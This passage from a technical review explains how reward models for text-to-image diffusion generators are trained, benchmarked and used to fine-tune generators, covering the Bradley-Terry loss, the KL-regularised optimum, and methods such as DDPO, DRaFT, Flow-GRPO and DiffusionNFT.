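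Other filters remove pairs. Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs with a confidence above 95% from the part of HPDv3 that their annotators labelled. This removes many errors, but also the evidence that some images are about equally good. A reward model trained on evenly split votes learns to give the two images similar scores. Without such pairs, it may learn to exaggerate the small differences that an optimiser mostly relies on.

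A filter can also use a reward model instead of repeated labels. In *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) scored the pairs in a later version of Pick-a-Pic with PickScore, a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic votes. They favoured pairs with a large difference between the two scores. They ignored which image scored higher, so a pair could pass even if the image the voter had rejected received a much higher score.

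Yang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train Stable Diffusion XL on less than 0.5% of the data. People preferred its images by a margin of 17% over those from a version trained on all the data, and the training took less than 1% of the computing time. This is good evidence that a small set of clear pairs can be more useful than a large mixed one, but it does not show that the discarded votes were wrong. They note that the images in low-margin pairs usually differ only in style, so another annotator might choose differently. These pairs contain the most information about differences in taste.

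Selecting by margin alone also lowered the average quality of the prompts from 6.8 to 5.7, as scored by a language model from 0 to 10, and reduced two of three measures of their variety. Yang and colleagues therefore added prompt quality and variety to the selection rule. When the rule included prompt quality, the trained generator produced less than half as much harmful content from neutral prompts as the version trained on all the data.

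## Tests of whether a reward model predicts and selects what people prefer

A developer filters the labels, then fits a reward model to them. Held-out tests and selection tests measure how good the reward model is without changing the generator.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Most reward models learn from compared pairs, using a loss that follows from the Bradley-Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of two images for the same prompt, the probability that a person picks A is:

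P(A) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives the second form, which depends only on the gap between the rewards. Training looks for rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product of all these probabilities into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

loss = average over labelled pairs of log[1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))]

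In the example of the two green dogs, the reward model gives picture A a reward of 1.4 and picture B a reward of 0.3. The person chose A, so the loss for this pair is log(1 + exp(−1.1)), or 0.29. If the person had chosen B, it would be 1.39. A model that gives both pictures the same reward has a loss of 0.69 either way. Training adjusts the gap between the rewards in proportion to the probability the model gave to the picture the person rejected. That probability is 0.25 if the person chose A and 0.75 if the person chose B, so training concentrates on the pairs the model ranks incorrectly.

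With one vote per pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, never reaching zero, because there are no dissenting votes to limit the gap. If three quarters of people choose A and the data include all their votes, the best gap is log 3, or about 1.1, because a larger one would raise the loss on the votes for B by more than it lowered the loss on the votes for A. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Before You Score* that an objective of this kind kept pushing the scores of preferred images towards the top of the scale and those of rejected images towards the bottom. They replaced it with one that stops rewarding a wider gap once the gap exceeds a set margin.

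Preference accuracy does not detect this problem because it measures only how often the preferred image gets the higher reward. A correctly ranked pair counts the same whether the rewards differ by 0.01 or by 5. Two reward models can therefore have the same accuracy and still give an optimiser very different signals.

### How reward models produce a number

The simplest rewards come from an image-text encoder such as CLIP. If u and v are its lists of numbers for the image and the prompt, the CLIP score is their cosine similarity:

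CLIP score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

CLIP converts an image and a prompt into two lists of numbers and measures their match by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. PickScore and Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) are versions of CLIP trained further on human choices. ImageReward starts from a similar network called BLIP, which combines the features of the image and the prompt, and adds a small network that turns the result into a reward. When Xu and colleagues trained on about 8,000 prompts, the BLIP version reached 65.1% accuracy and a CLIP-based version reached 63.0%. The BLIP version had already reached 63.1% with only 1,000 prompts.

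Many newer reward models add a scoring head to a vision-language model. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe one called SpatialScore in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*. They replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a small scoring network. A special marker at the end of the input gathers information from both the image and the prompt, and the scoring network converts it into a reward. Following HPSv3, the network produces a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single number, so that it can represent uncertainty. They trained the model with the Bradley-Terry loss.

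VQAScore uses a vision-language model without any training on preferences. The reward is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. This measures only the match to the prompt, so a blurred image and a sharp one can get similar rewards for "two green dogs on the table" if both show that scene.

Another approach is to have a vision-language model write a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and score each image against it. In *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the weights add up to 1, each criterion gets a score from 0 to 4, and the total is the weighted sum:

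total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_n s_n

Suppose a rubric for the green dogs gives a weight of 0.4 to the number of dogs, 0.4 to their colour and 0.2 to sharpness. Image A scores 4, 4 and 2, for a total of 3.6. Image B, which has a brown dog, scores 4, 2 and 4, for a total of 3.2. If the weights were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, B would win by 3.6 to 2.8. The rubric shows how much weight each quality is given, a choice that other reward models leave hidden in their networks.

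People rarely write these rubrics themselves. Kan and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the prompt, both images and the human label, and had it produce a rubric and scores that would explain the label. They discarded examples where the total scores favored the other image, then trained a smaller model on the rest. In *RationalRewards* (2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues used a similar method to train a reward model that writes a critique before it scores. They checked whether each critique led to the human choice when the label was hidden, and about 72% did. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) skips the training and merges rubrics that pass such a check into a single set of instructions for an existing model.

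These checks cannot show why a person chose an image. Someone may have picked it for its colours, while a rubric based on composition could select the same image. Kan and colleagues caution against treating the rubrics as guaranteed causal explanations.

### Comparing two images or scoring one

Some of these models compare two images and pick one, while others score each image separately. Optimisers usually need a reward for every image. With eight images for a prompt, comparing every pair takes 28 judgements, while scoring them separately takes eight. The optimiser in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* avoids the extra comparisons by generating only two images per prompt. It gives the winner a fixed positive reward and the loser a fixed negative one.

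Scoring images separately is often less accurate than comparing them directly, partly because of ties. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) tested both methods on Multimodal RewardBench 2 with Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available vision-language model. The model chose the right image in 59.4% of direct comparisons, but its separate scores put the images in the right order only 26.5% of the time. A second figure for separate scoring, 58.0%, appears to allow for ties, so most of the shortfall probably comes from pairs with equal scores. Bai and colleagues leave ties out of their accuracy figures for such models. If a model often gives two images the same score, this overstates its usefulness for optimisation, because equal rewards provide no training signal.

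Scores may also vary from one query to the next. Wang and colleagues report that general-purpose vision-language models can give noticeably different scores to images of comparable quality, and that this noise makes training unstable.

In direct comparison, the order of the images affects the verdict. For models without a rubric, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports a gap of 30 to 35 percentage points between the two orders. Rubrics derived from human choices reduced the gap to about 10 points. Hu and colleagues therefore present every pair in both orders and count both verdicts, so a model that always picks the first image scores 50%.

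### Early tests of ImageReward

Xu and colleagues tested ImageReward on 6,399 pairs of images from 466 prompts. It agreed with the human label 65.14% of the time, compared with 54.82% for the CLIP score, 57.35% for the LAION aesthetics predictor and 57.76% for the BLIP score. Even if ImageReward judged all of a prompt's pairs correctly or all of them incorrectly, the standard error would be only about two percentage points, so its lead over CLIP is unlikely to be chance. Label noise keeps the highest achievable accuracy well below 100%, as the agreement figures showed.

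A second test compared six generators. The researchers picked the best of ten images from each generator on each of 100 prompts, and then ranked the six. They compared this ranking with the order of the generators' average rewards, using the Spearman correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [n(n² − 1)]

ImageReward ranked all six in the same order as people did, so every rank difference is 0 and ρ is 1.00. The CLIP score ranked the top four in the order 2, 4, 3, 1, so the squared differences add up to 14 and ρ is 1 − 84/210, or 0.60.

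ImageReward's perfect ranking of the generators was an easier test than the one on which it scored 65% accuracy, because each generator's reward is averaged over 1,000 images and errors on single images can cancel out. One generator was also much weaker than the rest, with 74 wins, while each of the others had at least 340. The top three average rewards were close (0.26, 0.25 and 0.21), so their exact order may be partly due to chance. The comparison with FID's correlation of 0.09 isn't quite fair, because FID used MS-COCO captions instead of real user prompts. On those captions, ImageReward's correlation with the human ranking dropped to 0.77.

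The third test is closer to how people would use a reward model to select images without training a generator. Xu and colleagues took prompts with 9, 25 or 64 existing images, and each method selected its top three. Three annotators then ranked the selected images. They ranked ImageReward's picks above random ones 77.1% of the time on average, and above CLIP's 69.3% of the time.

A reward model with 65% accuracy can win 77% of comparisons with random picks because the two images in an ordinary test pair are often close in quality, while the top image of a large set is usually well above average. If quality and reward both follow bell curves, a reward with 65% accuracy has a correlation of about 0.45 with quality. The best of 25 images by that reward would then beat a random image about 74% of the time, not far from the measured 77%. So the selection result doesn't require ImageReward to be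 any better than its accuracy suggests.

Xu and colleagues used another 371 prompts, with eight images each, to measure how well the scorers recalled the best images and filtered out the worst. For a single pick, ImageReward scored 39.6% on recall and 49.1% on filtering, so it was better at spotting bad images than at identifying the best one. CLIP scored 27.2% and 29.7%, respectively.

### Results on newer images

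ImageReward's test images came from early versions of Stable Diffusion. Multimodal RewardBench 2, by Hu and colleagues, has 1,000 text-to-image pairs from much stronger generators, including GPT-image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. Its prompts come from five other benchmarks and test skills such as composition, reasoning and text rendering. In about 57% of the pairs, both images come from the same generator.

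On these pairs, ImageReward's accuracy was 54.0% and the CLIP score's 51.0%, barely above guessing. VQAScore reached 58.3%, and HPSv3, the best of the specialised reward models in the original comparison, reached 60.2%. General-purpose models did better without any training as reward models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 70.5% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 74.4%.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (May 2026) reports results on both this benchmark and the test set of HPDv3, the dataset Ma and colleagues used to train HPSv3.

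| Reward model or judge | HPDv3 test set | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 54.0% | −4.6 |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 58.6% | −7.0 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 60.2% | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2% | 57.6% | −9.6 |
| GPT-5 | 72.4% | 70.5% | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 75.1% | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a rubric | 78.3% | 78.9% | +0.6 |

With 1,000 pairs, a result near 60% has a margin of error of about ±3 points, so HPSv3 and PickScore may be equally good on the newer benchmark. The 0.2-point spread on the 78.9% result measures only how much it varies when the same test is repeated. A different sample of 1,000 pairs could easily shift the result by two points.

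Two later specialised models outperformed HPSv3 but stayed below 78.9%. The larger version of RubricRM, published in August 2026, reached 72.0%. Bai and colleagues' model, from October, scores one image at a time and reached 67.9% on pairs without ties. In *VIEScore2* (2026), also from October, models that give separate scores did worse, with GPT-5.6-terra reaching 61.4% and VIEScore2 57.4%.

Much of the progress comes from better starting models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model for HPSv3, scored only 50.4% before preference training. Kan and colleagues started with the newer Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 66.9% before they trained it, already well above HPSv3. Training it to imitate rubrics raised its score to 70.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 72.0%. Their added training pairs also include images from recent generators, which probably helps on a benchmark of recent images.

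### What a held-out test leaves out

HPSv3 scores about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro on the HPDv3 test set but 15 points lower on Multimodal RewardBench 2. The HPDv3 test set has the same image sources, labelling instructions and methods of choosing pairs as HPSv3's training data. The test pairs themselves were not in the training data, so memorising them does not explain the difference. A good score on this kind of held-out test shows that a reward model has learned the patterns in one dataset, including patterns that hold only there.

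For example, suppose many pairs in a dataset contain one image from an old generator and one from a new generator, and people usually prefer the new one. A reward model could do well by recognising the smooth textures of newer generators, without checking whether the image matches the prompt. This shortcut would also work on new pairs from the same dataset, but it would fail on pairs from a single generator, because both images have the same texture.

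Hu and colleagues found that even strong general-purpose judges are less accurate when both images in a pair come from the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. As with human agreement, the same-generator figures matter more for optimisation.

Hu and colleagues suggest that specialised reward models do poorly because they learned from images by older generators. The results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the two test sets also differ in their prompts and annotators, and Hu and colleagues removed pairs that nine AI judges found easy. All the models in the table that lack a rubric lost some accuracy, so part of HPSv3's drop probably reflects a harder test. But none of the others lost more than 10 points, so at least seven points of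 the drop are specific to HPSv3.

GenAI-Bench, a third test set, is separate from HPDv3 and was published in 2024, so its images come from older generators. Kan and colleagues found that HPSv3 was right on 70.9% of GenAI-Bench pairs and GPT-5.4 on 64.2%. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, HPSv3 scored 60.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 67.5%. Since HPSv3 can do well outside its own dataset, it is more likely that newer images and harder prompts cause much of its lower accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2.

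Label errors also affect these figures. Kan and colleagues found mismatched images and wrong labels in GenAI-Bench, so they had three experts relabel the pairs and kept only those where all three agreed with the original label. On the remaining pairs, HPSv3's accuracy rose to 81.0% and GPT-5.4's to 74.2%. Requiring unanimity also removes close calls, so the increase does not measure how many labels were wrong. HPSv3's accuracy ranges from 60% to 81% depending on the test set, so accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing which pairs were used.

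Average accuracy can also hide specific weaknesses. Tang and colleagues tested reward models on 365 pairs in which one image follows the spatial relations in the prompt and the other breaks at least one. They made both images with the same generator, using an altered prompt for the wrong one, so that general image quality would be little help in identifying the correct image.

| Reward model or judge | Accuracy on spatial relations |
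|---|---|
| ImageReward | 47.9% |
| PickScore | 50.9% |
| VQAScore | 60.3% |
| HPSv3 | 65.2% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% |
| SpatialScore | 95.8% |

ImageReward and PickScore do no better than chance here, so a generator trained to maximise either score could misplace objects without losing reward. SpatialScore beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by only two or three pairs. SpatialScore's test set was built in much the same way as its training data, so its 95.8% has the same limitation as HPSv3's 76.9%.

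Within Multimodal RewardBench 2, judges' accuracy varies with the source of the prompts. Hu and colleagues report a range of 48% to 78.5% on prompts from RealUnify, but only 47% to 66% on prompts from WISE, which require knowledge of the world. A developer whose users write prompts that require such knowledge should expect lower accuracy than the benchmark average.

### Best-of-N selection as a test

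Best-of-N selection, which Lee and colleagues tried on their own reward model, tests a reward model in use without training the generator. People compare the images the reward model picks with random images from the same generator. The reward model can't make the final judgement itself, because its own picks always have high rewards.

Testing which image a reward model picks from a set gives more weight than preference accuracy to errors about the highest-ranked images. Confusing the fifth-best image with the sixth-best lowers the model's accuracy but doesn't change its pick, while giving the highest reward to a badly flawed image makes that image the pick.

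Selection also has the advantage that a formula gives its KL divergence from the base model. Assume that no two images have exactly the same reward, and let u be the share of the base model's images with a lower reward than a particular image. That image wins if the other N − 1 all have lower rewards, which happens with probability u^(N−1). It could be any one of the N images, so selection makes it N × u^(N−1) times as likely as it was under the base model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected images:

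KL = ln N + (N − 1) × average of ln u

For the selected images, the average of ln u is −1/N, which gives:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence is 0.64 for N = 4, about 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. It grows slowly because doubling N never adds more than ln 2, or about 0.69. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested language models with N as high as 60,000, where the KL divergence is still only about 10.

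Selecting the highest-reward image out of N works mostly by discarding lower-reward images. It makes an image at most N times as likely as before. With N = 16, an image with nearly the highest possible reward becomes about 16 times as likely, while one with the median reward becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

Hu and colleagues checked whether a judge's accuracy on their benchmark predicts how well it selects outputs. Two generators of different strength made eight images for each prompt, and seven AI judges picked the best through knockout comparisons. With GPT-5 as the judge, FLUX's score on a separate test of complex prompts rose from 73% to 79%. Judges with higher accuracy on the benchmark generally made better picks, with a correlation above 0.8 for text-to-image and for each of the benchmark's three other tasks. With only seven judges, a single correlation of 0.8 could easily reflect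 a much weaker relationship, but the same pattern appeared with both generators on all the tasks. The final scores came from each test's own metric, not from new human comparisons. All seven judges were general-purpose models, so the result may not apply to specialised reward models.

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) uses both kinds of test, measuring accuracy on ImageReward's data and selection with GenEval. For each value of N, it draws 200 random subsets from a pool of images. This makes the results depend less on chance in a single draw, without generating new images each time.

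### Why a reward can pass these tests and fail under optimisation

Random errors in a reward make selection less effective, but they don't make it harmful. Gao and colleagues work through a case in which the reward equals the true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves. If the noise averages zero, the expected quality of an image with a given reward is:

expected quality = average quality + (reward − average reward) × V_q / (V_q + V_n)

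Here V_q is the variance of quality and V_n is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, half of any increase in reward is real improvement and half is noise. Quality still rises with reward, no matter how strong the selection. But in their experiments on language models, quality eventually fell while the reward kept rising, so this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation.

Rare and systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose one in 10,000 of the base model's images has a strange texture that people dislike but that gets the highest possible reward. Neither test would detect this flaw. A test set of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 images, so it has less than a one in five chance of including even one such image, and best-of-16 selection would pick one for only about one prompt in 600.

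An optimiser that generates eight images for each of 1,000 prompts in each of 100 rounds produces 800,000 images. About 80 would have the texture even if the generator never changed. Each earns the top reward, so the optimiser makes the texture more common, and the next round has more examples to reinforce. Selecting the best of N images can make an image at most N times more likely, but training has no such limit. Training can also combine features that never occurred together in the base model's images, and the reward model's labels don't cover those combinations.

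A KL divergence of 1.84 from training is not equivalent to the same divergence from best-of-16 selection. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than selection for the same amount of optimisation. They also point out that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour, while other changes increase the KL divergence without affecting the reward. A reward model that works well with best-of-16 selection has passed a test near the base model, but the KL formula for selection cannot be used to determine how far training can safely go.

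When Wang and colleagues optimised the generator Qwen-Image against rewards that consist of a single number, the reward kept rising while the images visibly deteriorated. They report that image quality improved along with the reward when they used their critique-writing model instead. They believe that a reward model is harder to exploit if it has to justify its scores, but their model's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 was only 64.2%, below that of several general-purpose models. Separate experiments are needed to test whether higher accuracy leads to better results from training.

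A preference test can detect flaws of this kind only if it includes the images that optimisation produces, or images with similar damage. Using the optimised generator's own images requires new labels each time the generator changes. Images from a generator optimised against one reward model may also fail to expose a flaw in another.

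## What theory says about optimising a generator against a reward

Unlike selection, training changes the generator, and some of the effects can be derived from mathematics alone. For a given reward, one can work out what a perfect optimiser would produce, and then see where each practical method departs from that result.

### The objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, write p(x) for the probability that the generator makes image x, p_base(x) for the same probability under the base model, and r(x) for the reward. Most of the theory assumes that the optimiser tries to maximise:

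objective = average of r(x) − β × KL(p ‖ p_base)

The average is over the generator's own images, and the KL divergence is the average of ln[p(x) / p_base(x)] over the same images. The constant β sets the size of the penalty, in units of reward, for moving away from the base model.

If β is 0, the best possible generator makes only the image with the highest reward, or only the images that tie for it. So when a generator trained without a penalty makes nearly the same picture every time, the optimiser may be working correctly.

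For β above 0, the optimum takes a few lines to find. Putting both terms into one average gives:

objective = −β × average of ln{p(x) / [p_base(x) × exp(r(x)/β)]}

The product in square brackets is not a probability distribution, because it need not add up to 1 over all images. Call its total Z, and let p*(x) be the product divided by Z. Then:

objective = β × ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on the generator. A KL divergence is never negative and equals 0 only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when p equals p*:

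p*(x) = p_base(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

When the objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, the optimum is the base distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and renormalised. Suppose that 10% of the base model's images for a prompt are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. At β = 0.5, the correct images get a total weight of 0.1 × exp(2), or 0.74, against 0.9 for the others, so their probability rises to 0.74/1.64, or about 0.45. At β = 0.1, it rises to 0.9996. The KL divergence from the base model is about 0.41 nats at β = 0.5 and 2.30 nats at β = 0.1.

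Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing here either, because the extra factor cancels when dividing by Z. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) absorbs β into the reward.

An image that the base model can never make also has probability 0 at the optimum, whatever its reward. But high-reward images that the base model makes very rarely can become common. If only one in a million of the base model's images is correct, the share of correct images at the optimum is 2% with β = 0.1 and 99.8% with β = 0.05.

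No method can calculate p* directly, because Z is a sum over all possible images. In practice, optimisers make many small changes to a network and may stop well short of the optimum.

### Penalising each step instead of the finished image

The KL penalty itself is hard to compute. A diffusion model can reach the same image by countless paths, and the probability of the image is the total over all of them. In DPOK, Fan and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with a quantity that is at least as large:

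KL for finished images ≤ sum over steps of the average KL between the two generators' next steps

In a standard sampler, each step draws the next, slightly cleaner picture from a Gaussian distribution. The network sets its mean, and a fixed schedule sets its variance σ². If μ and μ_base are the means of the trained and base generators, the KL divergence for one step is ‖μ − μ_base‖² / (2σ²), which is easy to calculate. Training also changes which noisy pictures the generator passes through, and this affects the penalty. To save computation, Fan and colleagues leave the term for this effect out of the gradient.

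The per-step penalty can have a different optimum from the penalty on finished images. Suppose the base model produces a correct image 20% of the time from half of all starting noises and never from the other half, so 10% of its images are correct overall. At β = 0.1, the optimum under the penalty on finished images is again 99.96% correct. But training does not change how the starting noise is drawn. At the optimum under the per-step penalty, the first half of the noises almost always produces correct images, the second half still never does, and only about 50% of the images are correct.

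Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that this bias disappears if the sampler adds enough noise during generation to make the finished image independent of the starting noise. They call such a sampler memoryless. The original diffusion sampler, DDPM, is memoryless, but the more common DDIM sampler usually adds no noise, and neither do most flow-matching generators. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) points out that the bias is largest in flow matching, where the starting noise fully determines the image. With no added noise, any change to the generator makes the penalty infinite, so the optimum is to leave the generator unchanged.

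Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only one noise schedule lets developers switch to a different sampler after training and still get the intended distribution. That schedule requires infinite noise at the first moment, so *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) cuts it off near the start.

### Reward-weighted training

Lee and colleagues trained their generator on images from the base model, weighting each one by its reward. Black and colleagues describe a more general method that alternates between sampling and training for several rounds. The weights can be exp(r/β), where r is the reward, or 1 for images above a reward threshold and 0 for the rest.

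If the generator fully maximised the weighted average of log p(x), its distribution would be the base distribution multiplied by the weights and renormalised. With weights of exp(r/β), it would reach p* in one round. With the reward as the weight, each image's probability is multiplied by the ratio of its reward to the average reward. If the average is 0.43, as it was for the base model on Lee and colleagues' test prompts, an image with the maximum reward of 1 becomes only 2.3 times as likely.

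For a diffusion model, however, the denoising error must replace −log p(x). The error is only an upper bound on −log p(x), up to a constant, so reducing it does not necessarily reduce −log p(x). Black and colleagues conclude that the guarantee from reinforcement learning does not apply and that the method maximises reward "only very approximately".

This objection applies to real networks with limited capacity. With unlimited data and a network that could represent any function, training on weighted images would reproduce the weighted distribution, just as ordinary training reproduces the distribution of its data. How much the bound matters in practice is therefore an empirical question.

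The bound also requires positive weights, because multiplying an upper bound by a negative number turns it into a lower bound. ImageReward's scores are often negative, so Fan and colleagues add a constant to every reward. This constant also works as a KL penalty, since it makes the weights more equal. For example, rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 differ by a factor of nine, but adding 1 to both reduces that factor to 1.7.

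### Treating each denoising step as an action

Black and colleagues avoid the bound with a method called denoising diffusion policy optimisation, or DDPO. The probability of a finished image is out of reach, but the probability of each step is a simple Gaussian. They therefore describe denoising in the terms of reinforcement learning:

- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture x_t.
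- The action is the next picture, x_(t−1), which the generator draws from its Gaussian.
- The reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it is r(x₀) for the finished image x₀.

The probability of a whole path is the product of its step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the network's weights is then:

gradient = average over paths of r(x₀) × sum over steps of ∇ log p(x_(t−1) | x_t, prompt)

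log p(x_(t−1) | x_t, prompt) = −‖x_(t−1) − μ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

For example, if the network's mean for one pixel at one step is 2.0, σ is 0.5 and the sampler draws 2.3, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is 0.3/0.25, or 1.2. A positive reward for the finished image moves the mean up towards 2.3, and a negative reward moves it down. Every step gets the same reward, even one that made the image worse. These errors cancel out only over many images, so the gradient is correct on average but noisy.

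This formula requires images from the current network, so each batch is good for only one update. To reuse a batch, Black and colleagues multiply each step's term by a ratio:

ratio = p(x_(t−1) | x_t, prompt) / p_old(x_(t−1) | x_t, prompt)

Here p_old comes from the network that generated the batch. This method, importance sampling, gives more weight to steps that the current network is more likely to take than the old one was. The ratio corrects for one step at a time and ignores changes to the rest of the path, so it becomes less accurate as the two networks drift apart. Black and colleagues limit the drift by clipping the ratio, which makes training more stable but the gradient somewhat less accurate. If the allowed range is 0.8 to 1.2, for example, a well-rewarded step stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more likely.

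DDPO needs only a number from the reward, so the reward can be the size of a JPEG file, an object detector's count or a score from a commercial model whose internal workings are secret. DPOK uses the same gradient and adds the per-step penalty.

### Passing gradients through the reward model

A reward model is a neural network, so we can compute how its score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) use this information in DRaFT, the method they describe in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. They generate an image in 50 steps, score it and apply the chain rule backwards through the reward model and then through every denoising step. This gives the exact derivative of the reward with respect to the generator's weights for each starting noise.

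Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so Clark and colleagues keep only the input to each step and recompute the rest when needed. They also train a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The gradient can still grow uncontrollably over a long chain of steps. A shorter version, DRaFT-K, computes the gradient through only the last K steps and treats the picture before them as fixed. Another version, for K = 1, adds fresh noise to the finished image, repeats the last step and combines the gradients to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate.

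Backpropagating through only the last K steps changes what the gradient measures. With K = 1, it measures how changing the last step would affect the reward if the earlier steps stayed the same. But the same network performs all 50 steps, so the update also changes the earlier ones, and the gradient doesn't account for how those changes affect the reward.

In ReFL, a slightly earlier method by Xu and colleagues, the generator stops at a random step between the 30th and 40th of 40 and predicts the clean image in one step. The reward model scores this prediction, and the gradient passes through that step only. Xu and colleagues chose this range because ImageReward's scores for such predictions do not reliably separate good images from bad ones until about step 30. They also include the ordinary training loss on captioned pictures to keep the generator stable.

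Clark and colleagues show that ReFL is identical to DRaFT-1 if ReFL always stops at the last step. Xu and colleagues found training on the last step alone very unstable, but Clark and colleagues found that it improved results the most for the computation used.

Neither DRaFT nor ReFL has p* as its optimum. DRaFT maximises reward with no KL penalty, and ReFL's extra loss keeps the generator close to a set of captioned pictures, which is a different constraint from the KL penalty. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues designed Adjoint Matching to reach p* using gradients. It takes the reward's gradient at the finished image and carries it backwards along the path, using only the base model. The generator then learns, by least squares, to change its velocity at each step by an amount computed from the carried-back gradient. With a memoryless sampler, the average loss has only one stationary point, which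 is the intended optimum. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) treats Adjoint Matching as one case of a more general regression objective.

All these methods need a reward with useful gradients. A detector's count of the dogs in an image jumps from two to three, so its gradient is zero between jumps and gives no direction for improvement. The probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" changes smoothly, but computing its gradient requires access to the model's weights. Clark and colleagues note that many other rewards have smooth approximations, though the guarantee then applies to the approximation rather than the original reward.

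### Comparing images within a group

DDPO needs randomness at each step, and an ordinary flow-matching generator has none after the starting noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add it without changing the distribution of images. Let t run from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image), let v be the velocity and let n = x + (1 − t)v, which is the network's estimate of the noise in picture x. Their sampler follows:

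dx = [v + (σ²/2t) × n] dt + σ dw

The last term adds random noise, and the term with n removes some of the old noise to compensate. With a perfect velocity and infinitely small steps, the noisy pictures at every t have the same distribution as before. In practice, Liu and colleagues use only 10 steps during training, compared with 40 afterwards. They report colour drift and blurred details in the 10-step images, so the generator they optimise produces lower-quality images than the one people will use.

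Each step is now a Gaussian, and the rest resembles DDPO, with the same ratios and clipping. The main difference is that an image's reward counts only relative to other images for the same prompt, in groups of 24:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

For a group of four images with rewards of 1.4, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.39. The advantages are 1.5, 0.3, −0.8 and −1.0, so the first two images become more likely and the last two less likely. Comparing the images makes the gradient less noisy because it removes the part of the reward they share.

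Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective. If the four rewards were 0.814, 0.809, 0.805 and 0.804, the advantages would not change. A prompt whose images receive nearly equal rewards therefore has as much influence as one whose rewards differ widely, and small errors in the reward can affect training as much as real differences in quality. Because the rewards are rescaled for each prompt, the same β is also in effect a weaker KL penalty on prompts whose rewards are close together.

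In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues calculate the per-step KL divergence from the squared difference between the tuned and base velocities. They set β to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering, and to 0.01 for PickScore. Their added noise has about a quarter of the variance in Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' schedule, and they made their example images without added noise. The proof that training leads to p* under any sampler therefore does not apply to Flow-GRPO.

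Scoring random variations and following the reward's gradient are more closely related than they look. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, show that Flow-GRPO's update is approximately an estimate of the gradient that passes through the reward. The argument rests on Stein's identity. If ε is standard Gaussian noise and s is its size, then:

average of r(x + sε) × ε = s × average of ∇r(x + sε)

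For example, if the reward is 3x, the left side averages 3s, which is s times the slope. Weighting random changes by their rewards and averaging them recovers the slope without differentiating the reward. The estimate is noisier than a direct gradient, but it accounts for all the remaining steps, which ReFL replaces with a single jump.

### Training on finished images with fresh noise

Zheng and colleagues' method, DiffusionNFT, works without step probabilities. The generator makes a group of images with any sampler, and the method uses only the finished images and their rewards. Zheng and colleagues subtract the group's average reward from each image's reward, then rescale and clip the result to get a number r between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is average. They treat r as the probability that the image is good.

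This divides the old generator's distribution into two overlapping parts. The good part is the old distribution multiplied by r and renormalised, and the bad part is the same with 1 − r. The average of r in the good part is the old average of r² divided by the old average of r, which is never lower than the old average of r. Moving to the good part therefore raises the average reward unless all the images score the same.

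To train the network, Zheng and colleagues add noise to the finished images, as in ordinary flow-matching training, and use this loss:

loss = average of r × ‖v⁺ − target‖² + (1 − r) × ‖v⁻ − target‖²

v⁺ = (1 − k)v_old + kv

v⁻ = (1 + k)v_old − kv

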